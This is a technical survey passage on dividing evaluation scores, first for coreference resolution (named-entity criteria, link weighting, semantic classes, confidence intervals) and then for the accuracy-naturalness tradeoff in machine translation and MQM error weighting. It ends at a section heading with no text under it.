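A program that recognises names and compares their spelling can correctly link many mentions of the same name, so the scores in the pronoun column are a better measure of what coreference resolution contributes. Pronouns can be hard to resolve because they may require common sense. In one OntoNotes article, a school official says that Al Gore is unlikely to be chosen for a post because he lacks academic experience. A system linked this "he" to the official. A database built from its output would falsely record that the official lacks academic experience.

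A builder also needs to know how common each type is. Nominals, such as "the company", make up about a quarter of the mentions of organisations in these texts, but less than 5% of the mentions of people. Errors on nominals therefore probably affect an application more for organisations than for people, even though the score for organisations is higher (0.47 against 0.26).

The nominal scores for people are also the least certain. The chains for most people can contain few nominals or none, and the definition doesn't specify how to score a gold chain that has none. The rule-based system's score on nominals rose from 0.03 in the 2018 version to 0.23 in the 2019 version, while its scores on names and pronouns rose by less than 0.07. A change in how the authors treated chains without nominals could explain the jump.

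"Score by mention type" can refer to quite different calculations, and Novák and colleagues publish two. In one, they keep only the chains that have at least one mention headed by, for example, a proper name, and compute the ordinary CoNLL score. This distinguishes the Doe and Roe outputs, because output 1 keeps its 0.75 while output 2 loses both chains and scores 0. By this calculation, the best system of 2026 scores 79.2 on chains with a proper name, 78.1 on chains with a pronoun and 73.7 on chains with a common noun.

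In the other calculation, they delete all mentions except those of one type. If only pronouns remain, output 2 matches the gold standard perfectly and output 1 doesn't, so a builder who relied on this score would choose the output that doesn't identify anyone. Novák and colleagues warn that the score covers only links between pronouns. Agarwal and colleagues' pronoun score avoids the problem because it uses the name to pair the chains before counting the pronouns. It is 0.73 for output 1 and 0 for output 2.

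### Swapped, merged and invented chains

The 2019 paper works through only those two outputs. Three more outputs for the same text show how other kinds of error affect the scores. The swapped output gives each man the other's pronouns, producing {John Doe, he4, he5} and {Richard Roe, he1, he2, he3}. The merged output puts all seven mentions into one chain. The sparse output, {John Doe, he1} and {Richard Roe}, has no wrong links but misses most of the pronouns. All the figures follow from the definitions.

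| Output | Standard score | NEC F1 | Names only | Pronouns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Output 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0.63 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Merged | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Sparse | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The new criteria clearly succeed on the swapped output, which attributes everything in the pronoun sentences to the wrong man but still has a standard score of 0.63. Its NEC F1 is 0.29, all of which is credit for the names themselves. This is a form of the mention identification effect that Moosavi and Strube found in B-cubed and CEAFe. The scores by mention type show exactly where the fault is, with 1.00 on names and 0 on pronouns.

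NEC F1 wrongly ranks the merged output above the sparse output, at 0.66 to 0.58. A database built from the merged chain would credit each man with the other's actions, while the sparse output would yield fewer facts, all of them about the right man. The gap is much wider under the standard score, so NEC F1 reduces this fault but does not remove it. The sparse output's score would fall to 0.33 if the scoring program dropped chains with only one mention, as the OntoNotes convention requires.

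Merging scores well because the gate requires the right name but allows a wrong one alongside it. The merged chain can also count as the best match for both men. CEAF allows each output chain only one partner. Under the same restriction here, the merged output would fall to 0.36 and the sparse one would stay at 0.58, which would correct their order.

The separate scores are some indication of merging, since the merged output scores 0.67 on names and the sparse output scores 1.00. But a low score on names could also mean that the system missed some forms of a name, and only a count of merged entities would distinguish the two errors. Agarwal and colleagues tracked merging and splitting but left both out of their tables because the errors were rare and about equally common in every system.

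That was reasonable for comparing the five systems, but a builder may care about rare but serious errors. One system merged Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary General, with Danilo Türk, an Assistant Secretary General. Another chain in Agarwal and colleagues' examples combined a man awaiting trial for murder with the wife he was accused of killing. The metric also penalises splitting lightly. A system that divided the five mentions of Frank Curzio into named chains of three and two scored 0.75 for him, though a database would have listed him as two people.

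NEC F1 does not penalise invented chains, because the mean runs only over gold chains. For example, a system might link a text's only mention of Chicago to an unrelated "it" that belongs to no gold chain. If output 1 contained this extra chain, or a hundred more, its NEC F1 would still be 0.83. NEC F1 penalises wrong mentions within a matched chain but has no precision for the chains themselves. Dividing the same total by the number of output chains would supply that precision, which is 0.55 with one invented chain. The harmonic mean of 0.55 and 0.83 is 0.66.

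### Name labels and exact spans

The calculation needs test texts in which someone has marked the names. Agarwal and colleagues used OntoNotes' labels to list the forms of each name in both the 2018 and 2019 versions. To decide which output chains contained a name, they used a labelling program in 2018 and OntoNotes' labels in 2019. The share of people not found fell from 25% to 16% for the rule-based system and from 32% to 28% for Lee's 2017 system. Other details may have changed between the versions, but some of the people counted as missing in 2018 probably had chains whose names the program had overlooked.

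Builders who want to use the criteria on their own documents will therefore have to label the names themselves or accept some error from a program that labels them. The error may be tolerable for news. Agarwal and colleagues cite a program that misses every name in only 4.7% of the chains for people, 5.7% for organisations and 1.1% for places.

Even with perfect labels, the evaluation would leave out many chains, because many things in a text have no name. Gatti and colleagues ran a name recogniser on three collections and gave each label to the other mentions in the same chain. This labelled 52.8% of the mentions in OntoNotes, but only 29.6% in LitBank, a collection of literary texts, and 22.8% in PreCo, whose texts use simple everyday vocabulary. They object that four broad labels (person, organisation, location and miscellaneous) give little information about the rest, and propose finer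 classes that include common nouns.

The rule for matching mentions suits the authors' purpose less well. If the gold mention is "Mr Joe from Boston" and the system returns "Mr Joe", the chain still qualifies as a candidate because the name identifies the person, but the F1 calculation counts "Mr Joe" as wrong. The authors kept exact matching for consistency with existing scoring programs, though the shorter phrase would work just as well in a database of facts about Mr Joe. In 2018 they found that allowing a difference of a few words raised scores by up to 12 points. The rule-based system gained most and caught up with the Stanford neural system, which had been 7 points ahead.

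Exact matching also exaggerated differences between kinds of text. Lee's 2017 system scored 0.41 on newswire and 0.70 on broadcast news, while the Stanford neural system scored 0.59 and 0.58. The gaps shrank under the looser rule. A builder working with newswire might have rejected Lee's system because of where its phrases began and ended.

### A system built for the criteria

In 2018 Agarwal and colleagues also built a simple system to do well on their criteria. It finds people's names with a name recogniser, groups similar names, and attaches each singular first- or third-person pronoun to a nearby preceding name, subject to a few rules about gender and grammar. It missed only 12.5% of the people and scored 0.685 on the new F1, against 0.572 for the best existing system. Its standard score was 0.67, slightly below the 0.71 of Lee's 2017 system.

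The gain looks real. The score on names rose from 0.61, the best among existing systems, to 0.73, and the score on pronouns rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

The system for people made almost no attempt at nominals and scored 0.01 on them, which hardly affected its total because nominals are rare for people in news. A similar system for organisations scored only 0.41, against 0.55 for Lee's, and one for places scored 0.63 against 0.75. A builder could not have predicted either result from the success with people. Organisations have a larger share of nominals, which may partly explain their lower score, but this can't explain the result for places, where most non-name mentions are pronouns.

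### Weighting the links instead

Chen and Ng (2013), in *Linguistically Aware Coreference Evaluation Metrics*, had already noticed that the standard metrics treat names and pronouns alike. They kept those metrics but weighted each link by the types of mention it connects. Links that involve a name get the highest weight, links that involve a nominal but no name get less, and links between two pronouns get the least (1, 0.75 and 0.5 in one of their settings). Chains with a single mention have a separate weight.

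Chen and Ng choose the fewest links that connect every mention in a chain. If several sets qualify, they take the one with the greatest total weight, known as a maximum spanning tree. Doe's gold chain is worth 3, because each of the three pronouns can link directly to the name. Without the name, the three pronouns need two links, worth only 1 in total. These weights replace the usual counts in MUC, B-cubed and CEAF. Only links between mentions of different entities reduce precision, so a system that links two pronouns correctly but misses the name loses recall, not precision.

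For the Doe and Roe text, the gold chains are worth 3 + 2 = 5. Output 1 recovers 2 + 1 = 3, so its weighted MUC recall is 0.60 and its F1 remains 0.75. Output 2 recovers 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is 0.46. Output 2's F1 falls to 0.26 with steeper weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Chen and Ng tested their weights on a short Bible passage that addresses Jerusalem as "you" seven times. Three of their invented outputs link these pronouns to "it", "the city" and "Jerusalem", respectively. Ordinary MUC scores all three at 80.0, while the weighted version scores them at 58.5, 66.2 and 73.0.

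Another output links the seven pronouns to Jesus, who is speaking, and has a weighted MUC score of 83.6. Some of that score comes from resolving the other pronouns correctly, but the output ranks first on three of the four weighted metrics even though it confuses the speaker with the city he addresses. Weighting links doesn't stop merged chains from scoring well either. The merged Doe and Roe chain has a weighted MUC of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for the sparse output.

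Under Chen and Ng's weights, one name in a chain is enough, because every other mention can then link to it at full weight. This answers the objection by Agarwal and colleagues that an evaluation need not consider the type of every link, since an application needs only one name per chain. The two groups disagree on whether a chain without a name should get partial credit or none, and a builder who wants to give none can set the weights for the other links close to zero.

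The weights are also hard to justify for any particular use, because Chen and Ng offered them as a starting point for discussion and did not derive them from an application. Even a builder who accepts the weights may find the score hard to interpret. A weighted MUC score of 0.46 could mean that a system grouped the pronouns well and left out every name, as output 2 does, or that it found 30% of the links and attached them all to the right names. The share of entities not found, which is 100% for output 2, distinguishes these two cases.

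## Other ways to divide a coreference score

NEC F1 suits people who store facts under names. Developers of summarization programs, scholars who count the characters in a novel and companies that track mentions of diseases need other things from a coreference system. Researchers have proposed other ways to divide the score for these uses.

### By what the application does with a mention

Tuggener (2014) pointed out in *Coreference Resolution Evaluation for Higher Level Applications* that whether a link is correct depends on its use. Tuggener describes three kinds of application and gives each its own rule for judging links.

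Some programs follow an entity through a text step by step, for example to learn typical sequences of events. For these programs, each mention in the output chain must directly follow the same mention as in the gold chain. If the gold chain is A-B-C-D and the output is A-B-D, D counts as wrong because it follows B instead of C.

A summariser that copies the sentence "She resigned" needs a noun to replace "she", and a translation program may need the noun's grammatical gender. For both uses, the nearest earlier name or description in the output chain must belong to the same gold chain as the pronoun. It does not matter if the output chain omits another pronoun between them.

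A program that searches for opinions about Barack Obama needs coreference chains it can find by name. Tuggener treats the first mention in each chain that is a name or description as the chain's anchor, then combines a score for finding the anchors with a score for the other mentions in each chain found.

The first two rules count a wrong link (W), a gold mention attached to the wrong antecedent, separately from a mention left unresolved (FN):

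$$R = \frac{TP}{TP + W + FN}, \qquad P = \frac{TP}{TP + W + FP}$$

Tuggener applied the rules to the Berkeley, IMS and Stanford systems on the 2012 English test set. All figures except the CoNLL score are F1 scores.

| Score | Berkeley | IMS | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL score | 61.6 | 57.4 | 55.7 |
| Previous mention, all | 56.8 | 55.5 | 52.2 |
| Previous mention, personal pronouns | 66.2 | 68.9 | 63.3 |
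| Nearest noun, all | 55.4 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Nearest noun, "he" | 76.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Nearest noun, "she" | 48.1 | 54.6 | 51.6 |
| Anchor, all | 63.4 | 55.2 | 55.3 |
| Anchor, people | 67.1 | 52.7 | 61.6 |

Berkeley ranks first on all three new totals and on the CoNLL score, so the new totals would not have changed anyone's choice of the best system, but the more detailed scores might have. Berkeley scores almost 29 points lower on "she" than on "he", a gap that appears only in the breakdown by individual pronoun in Tuggener's slides. IMS resolves only ten more cases of "she" correctly than Berkeley (162 against 152), but it makes far fewer wrong links (113 against 160).

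The counts behind the scores are also useful. Across all personal pronouns, Berkeley finds a correct noun 2,687 times and IMS 2,243 times, but Berkeley also supplies a wrong noun more often, 2,324 times against 1,663. A summariser that can safely leave a pronoun in place might therefore do better with IMS, even though IMS has an F1 two points lower.

### By the length of the chain

Novels raise a different problem because their coreference chains can be much longer. *How to Evaluate Coreference in Literary Texts?* (Duron-Tejedor, Amsili and Poibeau, 2024) compares OntoNotes with the French novel *Manon Lescaut*. An OntoNotes document has 13 chains averaging 4.1 mentions. *Manon Lescaut* has 143 chains, which average 83 mentions when characters mentioned only once are left out, and nearly half of all the mentions refer to one man, the Chevalier des Grieux.

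They propose scoring long chains, shorter chains and singletons separately with the usual metrics. Long chains, especially those with a name, mostly represent the main characters, and shorter chains represent minor characters. Singletons matter to anyone counting how many people a novel contains. They concede that separate scores may make systems harder to compare, but argue that the existing scores don't allow a sound comparison anyway.

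Results from the 2026 shared task support scoring singletons separately. The systems DAggerCoref and Stanza had nearly equal official scores, 67.6 and 67.0. When Novák and colleagues included singletons, DAggerCoref fell to 58.8 because it outputs almost no singletons, while Stanza rose to 68.5.

Separating long chains from short ones is harder. Duron-Tejedor and colleagues don't specify how long a chain must be to count as long, and they don't test the division on any system's output. A cut-off would recreate the problem that led Novák and colleagues to abandon their metric for long-range entities, because a system that splits a main character's chain into pieces may have no long chain left to score.

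A year later, one of the three proposers returned to the usual metrics. Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, tested a system on three complete French novels, with the correct mentions supplied. It scored 96.6 on MUC, 52.4 on B-cubed and 46.5 on CEAFe, compared with 92.4, 70.7 and 75.6 on extracts of about 2,000 words.

MUC can stay so high because its formula counts links. The longest chain in the novels has 4,932 mentions, so MUC requires 4,931 links. Cutting the chain in half breaks only one of them, but halves the B-cubed recall of every mention in the chain. Readers can therefore already suspect trouble with the main characters from the three components, but not from their mean of 65.2.

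How much such breaks matter depends on the use. Bourgois and Poibeau used their system to infer the gender of characters in a larger collection that includes the novels. Explicit clues and a list of first names identified the gender of 38.4% of mentions of male characters and 47.4% of mentions of female characters. Applying the inferred gender to every mention in the same chain raised these figures to 91.6% and 93.4%, while precision fell from about 99% to 95.4% and 90.4%. The system can still infer the right gender for a character split across two chains if each chain contains a clue such as "Mrs", but someone using the chains to count characters would count that character twice.

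### By the kind of error

Errors can also be divided by type. The program in *Error-Driven Analysis of Challenges in Coreference Resolution* (Kummerfeld and Klein, 2013) turns a system's output into the gold annotation step by step. It corrects mention boundaries, splits chains that mix entities, removes extra mentions, adds missing ones and merges what belongs together. It then sorts these changes into seven types of error, such as a missing mention, a divided entity or two conflated entities.

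Kummerfeld and Klein warn that scoring mentions by type can mislead. In their example, a system misses one "he" that refers to Bill Clinton and puts "I", "I" and "myself" from a Clinton speech in a separate chain from his name. A count of wrong pronoun links would not show that the first error is a missed mention and the second is a divided entity.

Two entrants in the 2011 contest had B-cubed scores of 55.9 and 55.6 and MUC scores only 0.2 apart, but one added more than twice as many extra mentions as the other. On the test set, ten of the best systems made an average of 1,690 conflation errors and 2,082 division errors. In at least 60% of the errors of each type, the misplaced piece consisted entirely of pronouns.

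### By what the chain refers to

Gatti and colleagues divide the score into 29 semantic classes, including people, events, diseases, food and money. Their labels come from CNER, a program that recognises both names ("Rome") and common nouns ("city").

1. Compare each mention $m$ with each phrase $c$ that CNER has labelled, and measure their overlap as the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either:

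$$\Omega(m, c) = \frac{|m \cap c|}{|m \cup c|}$$

The mention takes the label of the phrase with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.5. In practice, exactly 0.5 seems to be enough, since "Mr. Clinton" gets its label from "Clinton" in the paper's example. "The driver of the train" shares only one of its five words with "driver", so it gets no label at this stage.

2. Give each chain the most common label among its mentions, then give that label to every mention in the chain, including the pronouns. If two labels tie, the one with the higher average overlap wins.

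Each class then gets two scores. Mention F1 measures whether the system found the right mentions with exact boundaries, regardless of how it linked them. Link F1 measures whether the system put the right pairs of mentions in the same chain. Gatti and colleagues compute Link F1 with the correct mentions supplied. Because it counts every pair, a chain of 50 mentions contributes 1,225 links, while a chain of two contributes one. Link F1 for people therefore depends mostly on the people a text mentions most often.

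The first step labels 53% of the mentions in OntoNotes, 38% in LitBank and 71% in PreCo. The second step raises these figures to between 87% and 89%, while ordinary name labels cover 23% to 53%. Most of the mentions still unlabeled are in chains made up only of pronouns. In PreCo, 38% of pronouns get no label, so the scores by class exclude them.

Gatti and colleagues checked the labels by hand on 30% of the LitBank test set and found a precision of 90%, a recall of 87% and an F1 of 88%. These scores are good, but people make up 83% of LitBank's mentions, and the method finds no diseases or plants there. We therefore learn little from the check about the rare classes, where errors distort the scores most. If CNER mislabelled a single 12-mention chain about a person as a disease, it would add 66 links to a class that has only 10 in OntoNotes.

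The main experiment trained a separate version of the same system on each of the three collections and tested each version on all three. The table gives Link F1 averaged over classes, with the score over all links in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on OntoNotes | Tested on LitBank | Tested on PreCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 0.77 (0.92) | 0.53 (0.89) | 0.57 (0.77) |
| LitBank | 0.43 (0.80) | 0.53 (0.80) | 0.47 (0.82) |
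| PreCo | 0.47 (0.82) | 0.46 (0.77) | 0.82 (0.94) |

On PreCo, the LitBank version scored higher than the OntoNotes version over all links, but lower when every class counted equally. It linked people well but did badly on much else. In one text, it failed to connect "colon cancer" with "the cancer" even when given both mentions. Finding mentions was even harder. Averaged over classes, Mention F1 was 0.78 to 0.93 when a version was tested on its own collection and 0.31 to 0.53 on the others.

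Gatti and colleagues then tried to repair the LitBank version. They had GPT-5.1 write three stories of about 2,000 words each, full of the classes that LitBank lacks. They annotated the stories by hand twice, once under LitBank's rules, which cover only six entity types, and once covering everything. The scores below are averages over OntoNotes and PreCo, and the last two columns are also averaged over classes.

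| Training data | CoNLL score | Mention F1 | Link F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBank | 48.6 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| LitBank and stories, LitBank's rules | 48.3 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| LitBank and stories, everything annotated | 51.1 | 37.5 | 32.0 |

A gain of 2.5 points in the CoNLL score is a lot for three short documents. Since the same stories brought no such gain when annotated under LitBank's rules, the gain must come from the added annotation, not the extra text. But LitBank's guidelines already state which types they leave out, so finding this gap didn't require scores for 29 classes. The experiment also lacks a comparison with three fully annotated stories chosen without the diagnosis.

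### When annotation rules cause the failures

The LitBank version learned to ignore diseases from its training texts, so its low score partly reflects a difference in what the task includes. Porada's doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), examines this problem across seven English collections. Porada borrows a distinction from the social sciences between a concept and the procedure used to measure it, and shows that the collections differ on both.

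PreCo, for example, links two general uses of "trees", while OntoNotes usually doesn't. In "He is the teacher", PreCo puts "he" and "the teacher" in one chain and OntoNotes leaves them unlinked. Porada trained one system on each collection and scored each affected type of mention by averaging B-cubed over only the mentions of that type. The table shows recall and precision on the OntoNotes test set.

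| Type of mention (number in the gold standard) | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
|---|---|---|
| All (19,764) | 77.6, 81.6 | 62.5, 45.8 |
| Generic, such as "trees" (1,182) | 47.0, 63.8 | 52.9, 8.1 |
| Modifiers, such as "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities" (412) | 81.2, 80.9 | 73.5, 14.3 |
| Linked by "is" (12) | 66.7, 40.0 | 40.5, 0.4 |

On generic mentions, the PreCo version has higher recall than the other version, but its F1 is only 14.0, against 54.1, because its precision is very low. It produced 1,158 links of the "he is the teacher" kind, while OntoNotes has 12 such mentions. Many of these links are correct by PreCo's rules, and a builder who wants them would be wrong to reject the system because of its score.

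The four types that Porada separates (the three above and mentions nested inside others) make up 34% of the mentions in PreCo, so the choice of rules can change the total considerably. It can also change how systems rank. The system LinkAppend beat a rival on four of five unfamiliar collections but lost on LitBank, 64.3 to 65.5. Porada suggests that the rival did better there because it outputs fewer mentions and LitBank annotates fewer kinds of mention.

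Different rules are only part of the explanation. OntoGUM follows the same guidelines as OntoNotes, yet the version trained on OntoNotes scored only 20.4 on OntoGUM's generic mentions. Porada recommends reporting scores by type but says these scores establish correlations, not causes. In a separate experiment, Porada gave five systems comparable underlying language models, and a design from 2018 came within a point of the newest ones. Much of the apparent improvement from newer designs had come from better language models, and no way of dividing the score would have revealed this.

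Repairing the LitBank version by annotating everything brought its training data closer to PreCo's rules, and its CoNLL score rose by 4.2 points on PreCo but only 0.8 on OntoNotes. Given the findings above, some of the PreCo gain probably came from the system learning a different definition of the task.

### One name, several scores

Porada notes that there is no standard way to compute scores by type, and the differences between methods are not small. Here are four published ways to score pronouns, applied to the earlier Doe and Roe outputs. Only output 1 keeps the names, and only output 2 keeps every pronoun.

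| Pronoun score (F1) | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuggener, previous mention | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tuggener, nearest noun | 0.75 | 0 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.73 | 0 |
| Porada, B-cubed over pronouns | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Each score is reasonable for some purpose, but a reader who finds "pronoun F1" in two papers can't compare the figures without checking the formulas. Researchers had the same problem with variants of B-cubed until they adopted a shared scoring program. Tuggener, Kummerfeld and Klein, and Gatti and colleagues all released their programs, but researchers have not settled on any of them. For now, the practical solution is to publish system outputs so that anyone can divide the scores as they need.

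### Classes with ten cases

Every division also leaves fewer cases in each part. In Porada's results, the version trained on a collection called Phrase Detectives scores 0 on modifiers in OntoNotes (412 modifiers), PreCo (2,163) and ARRAU (545). It scores 100 on a collection of television dialogue that has only seven modifiers.

A confidence interval shows how little such a figure means. Suppose a class has 10 mentions and a system resolves 5 of them correctly. With $\hat p = 0.5$, $n = 10$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

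$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = 0.50 \pm 0.26$$

The system's true rate could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 0.76. Another system that resolves 8 of the 10 has an interval from 0.49 to 0.94, so the test can't reliably separate the two. With 100 mentions, the first interval narrows to between 0.40 and 0.60, and narrowing it to 0.05 on either side takes about 380 mentions.

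Even these intervals are too narrow for coreference, because they assume that cases are independent, but mentions in the same chain tend to succeed or fail together. Gatti and colleagues report a Link F1 of 0.588 for diseases in OntoNotes, based on 10 cases, and 1.000 for plants, based on 5. The cases appear to be links, since the column adds up to about 99,000 and the test set has fewer than 20,000 mentions. All 10 disease links could come from one chain of five mentions, and the score would then describe only how the system handled one disease in one document.

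Averaging over classes doesn't remove the problem, because it gives plants the same weight as people. Novák and colleagues had a similar problem with whole datasets. They left out two datasets of under 11,000 words each because their unstable scores affected the overall average too much. Merging the rarest semantic classes would help, as would printing the number of chains beside each score. With 29 classes, a few will also look weak by chance, so a builder should confirm a low score on new texts before paying for more training data.

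## Machine translation: accuracy and naturalness measured separately

Separate coreference scores help users with different needs, but one system can still come first on all of them, as Lee's 2018 system did for people, organisations and places. In translation, no system may be able to come first on both accuracy and naturalness. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically that beyond a certain point a translation system can become more accurate only by sounding less natural.

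### Accuracy, naturalness and the best of both

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". An English speaker would say "My teacher is nice", but this omits that the teacher is a woman, which the German noun indicates. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd.

Accuracy here means closeness in meaning to a reference, which can be a human translation, the source text or both. A metric gives each translation an inaccuracy score, which is lowest when the translation means the same as the reference. If $\Delta(Q)$ is the average inaccuracy of system $Q$, the system's accuracy is $-\Delta(Q)$. This definition covers nearly all the usual metrics, from BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, to Comet, a trained neural metric.

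Naturalness is a property of the system's output as a whole. Let $Q_y$ be the distribution of the system's translations of texts drawn at random from the source language, and let $R_y$ be a distribution of texts originally written in the target language. The system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell the two distributions apart. Its naturalness is $-D(Q_y, R_y)$, where $D$ is a statistical distance that equals zero only when the distributions are identical. A program that ignores its input and prints random texts drawn from $R_y$ would be perfectly natural but useless for translation.

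Flamich and colleagues then define the best accuracy that any system can reach with a naturalness of at least $N$:

$$A(N) = \max_{Q} \{-\Delta(Q)\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad -D(Q_y, R_y) \ge N$$

$A(N)$ cannot increase with $N$, because raising $N$ can only remove systems from the allowed set, and removing systems cannot raise the maximum.

The curve is also concave if $D$ is convex in its first argument, which means that mixing two systems' outputs gives a distance no greater than the weighted average of their distances. Suppose a mixed system uses the most accurate system at naturalness $N_0$ for some share of its translations and the most accurate system at $N_1$ for the rest. Its accuracy is the weighted average of the two systems' accuracies, and its naturalness is at least the weighted average of $N_0$ and $N_1$. The most accurate system at that average naturalness is at least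 as accurate as the mixture, so the curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Each equal step towards perfect naturalness therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the step before.

In the teacher example, suppose that a system translates only sentences of this kind, that the metric gives 1.0 to a version with "female" and 0.8 to one without it, and that English writers include the word in 2% of such sentences. A system that includes it in a share $q$ of its translations has an accuracy of $0.8 + 0.2q$ and a naturalness of $-|q - 0.02|$, the negative of its distance from English usage. With perfect naturalness, accuracy is 0.804. A system that always writes "female" has an accuracy of 1.0 and a naturalness of −0.98. Between these points the curve is a straight line, the simplest concave shape. Sentences like "My female teacher is nice" lower a system's naturalness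 only if the system writes them more often than English writers do.

### Where the conflict comes from

A flat line is also concave and never rises, so these two properties don't prove that there is a conflict. The proof comes from a separate argument about the most accurate system possible. That system's output is perfectly natural only if its distribution is the same as $R_y$. Whoever runs the evaluation chooses $R_y$, so they could remove the conflict by choosing that distribution. In the teacher example, this would mean declaring that natural English always specifies the sex of a female teacher.

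Flamich and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the standard of naturalness for one language not depend on another. Otherwise "natural English" would mean one thing in translations from German and another in translations from Japanese, which they consider absurd. If $R_y$ is fixed independently, a match would be a coincidence, so they conclude that there is almost always a conflict. The argument doesn't show how large the conflict is, but they expect it to be mild between Spanish and Catalan and worse between Hungarian and Swahili.

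The requirement is reasonable for style but harder to defend for content. German newspapers mention the Bundestag more often than English ones do, so a critic could use topic alone to distinguish a large set of flawless translations from English journalism. The definition counts this difference as unnaturalness, and a system could reduce it only by changing what the news is about. Flamich and colleagues let evaluators choose a different $R_y$ for each domain, which helps, but a standard matched to the topics of the German texts again depends on those texts. Some of the conflict therefore comes from the definition and would not bother any reader.

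The conflict between accuracy and naturalness also depends heavily on how many translations the metric scores as equally good. If many paraphrases get the top score, many systems can tie for most accurate, and one of them may be close to $R_y$. The conflict should therefore be weaker under metrics that measure meaning than under those that measure overlap with the wording of one reference. Consistent with this, Flamich and colleagues found that neural metric scores kept rising with human fluency ratings for longer than word-overlap scores did.

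They also prove a result that doesn't need the requirement. The standard here is the distribution of human translations, which does depend on the source language. If source sentences can have more than one translation, no metric has a best-scoring system that matches this distribution and keeps matching it whenever the source texts change slightly. This is because a system that varies its choices as human translators do never scores better on average than one that always picks the highest-scoring translation. The conclusion is weaker because the most accurate system could still be perfectly natural on one particular set of texts.

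### Evidence from the 2024 contest

Flamich and colleagues tested their theory on the 2024 entries to the yearly contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They first estimated the curve for English to German. They used one language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to generate 1,024 candidate translations of each sentence. They measured naturalness by how predictable the wording was to another, Gemma 2, with 20,000 entries from German news as the standard. For each sentence they picked the candidate with the highest sum of accuracy and weighted naturalness, and they repeated this with weights from 0.0001 to 10,000. The resulting curve fell and was concave, both for Comet and for chrF, which compares character sequences, and all the contest systems lay below it.

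This supports the theorem less than it seems to. Picking candidates by a weighted sum always produces a falling, concave curve, so the shape doesn't test the theorem. Flamich and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate is always too high because they chose the best candidate separately for each sentence, so it is unsurprising that real systems fell short of it.

The human judgements are better evidence. Annotators had marked errors in the translations for three language pairs, and Flamich and colleagues used these marks to calculate separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The two scores rose together among the weaker systems but tended to conflict among the best, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese.

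In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) used the same data to count the pairs of systems that the two scores ranked in opposite orders. They found 38 of 136 pairs for English to German (28%), 23 of 78 for English to Spanish (29%) and 20 of 78 for Japanese to Chinese (26%). Unrelated scores would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the more accurate of two systems is usually also the more fluent.

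The theory can explain both patterns. A weak system is far below the curve, and a repair such as untangling a garbled sentence improves both accuracy and naturalness. Close to the curve, no such repairs are left, so any gain in one quality reduces the other. Developers who keep tuning a system for an accuracy metric would see its output become more natural at first and less natural later. Flamich and colleagues think this happened to Unbabel's entry, which they believe the company tuned for Comet. The entry led the contest on automatic metrics, but human judges preferred other systems, and its fluency was weaker than its accuracy.

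However, a conflict between accuracy and naturalness among the best systems doesn't prove that they have reached a limit. If we select only the systems that no rival beats on both scores, the more accurate ones must be less natural, and the same pattern would appear with any two qualities. A builder still has to choose among existing systems. Flamich and colleagues suggest plotting each system by its accuracy and naturalness, so that someone translating legal documents and someone translating novels can choose different ones.

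### Marking errors with MQM

The annotators in the contest used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for marking translation errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version that WMT adopted. Professional translators read each segment (usually a sentence) in the context of its document and highlight up to five errors. They give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. The usual score is the sum of the penalties below for each segment, averaged over all segments, so lower is better.

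| Mark | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to annotate | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |

One major error therefore costs as much as five ordinary minor errors or 50 minor punctuation errors.

In an invented example, two translations of a three-sentence safety notice get the same total penalty. The first has one major mistranslation and two minor grammar errors, for a penalty of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The second has seven minor grammar errors, which also add up to 7. Both score 2.33 per segment, but the first has an accuracy penalty of 5 and the second has none. Anyone who has to follow the notice should prefer the second. The tie also depends on the weights. The first translation's penalty would be 12 if a major error counted for 10, as the original MQM standard recommends, and 5 if it counted for 3.

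Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which best balanced telling the systems apart with keeping their ranking stable when the data was resampled. That is a sensible way to set up a contest, but it is unrelated to how much a major error matters to a user. Users can still apply their own weights afterwards because the individual error marks are kept, which isn't possible with a single rating from 0 to 100.

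Reweighting doesn't always change the choice. In the 2020 contest for English to German, the system from Tohoku University and its partners had penalties of 1.40 for accuracy and 0.61 for fluency, while eTranslation had 1.78 and 0.56. In Freitag and colleagues' results, eTranslation was the most fluent machine system but third among the machine systems overall. Its fluency lead over the Tohoku system is so small that a user would have to give fluency errors roughly eight times their standard weight before eTranslation became the better choice.

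The total penalty mostly reflects accuracy. Fluency errors made up 34% of all errors marked for English to German but only 13% of the machine systems' total penalty, because annotators labelled 1.8% of them major, compared with 24% of accuracy errors. The instructions may encourage this difference. The MQM guidelines used for *Error Span Annotation* (2024) define a minor error as style, grammar or word choice that could be better, while their definition of a major error begins with seriously changed meaning. The weight of 5 for major errors then also gives extra weight to accuracy.

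### How the testing of metrics favours accuracy

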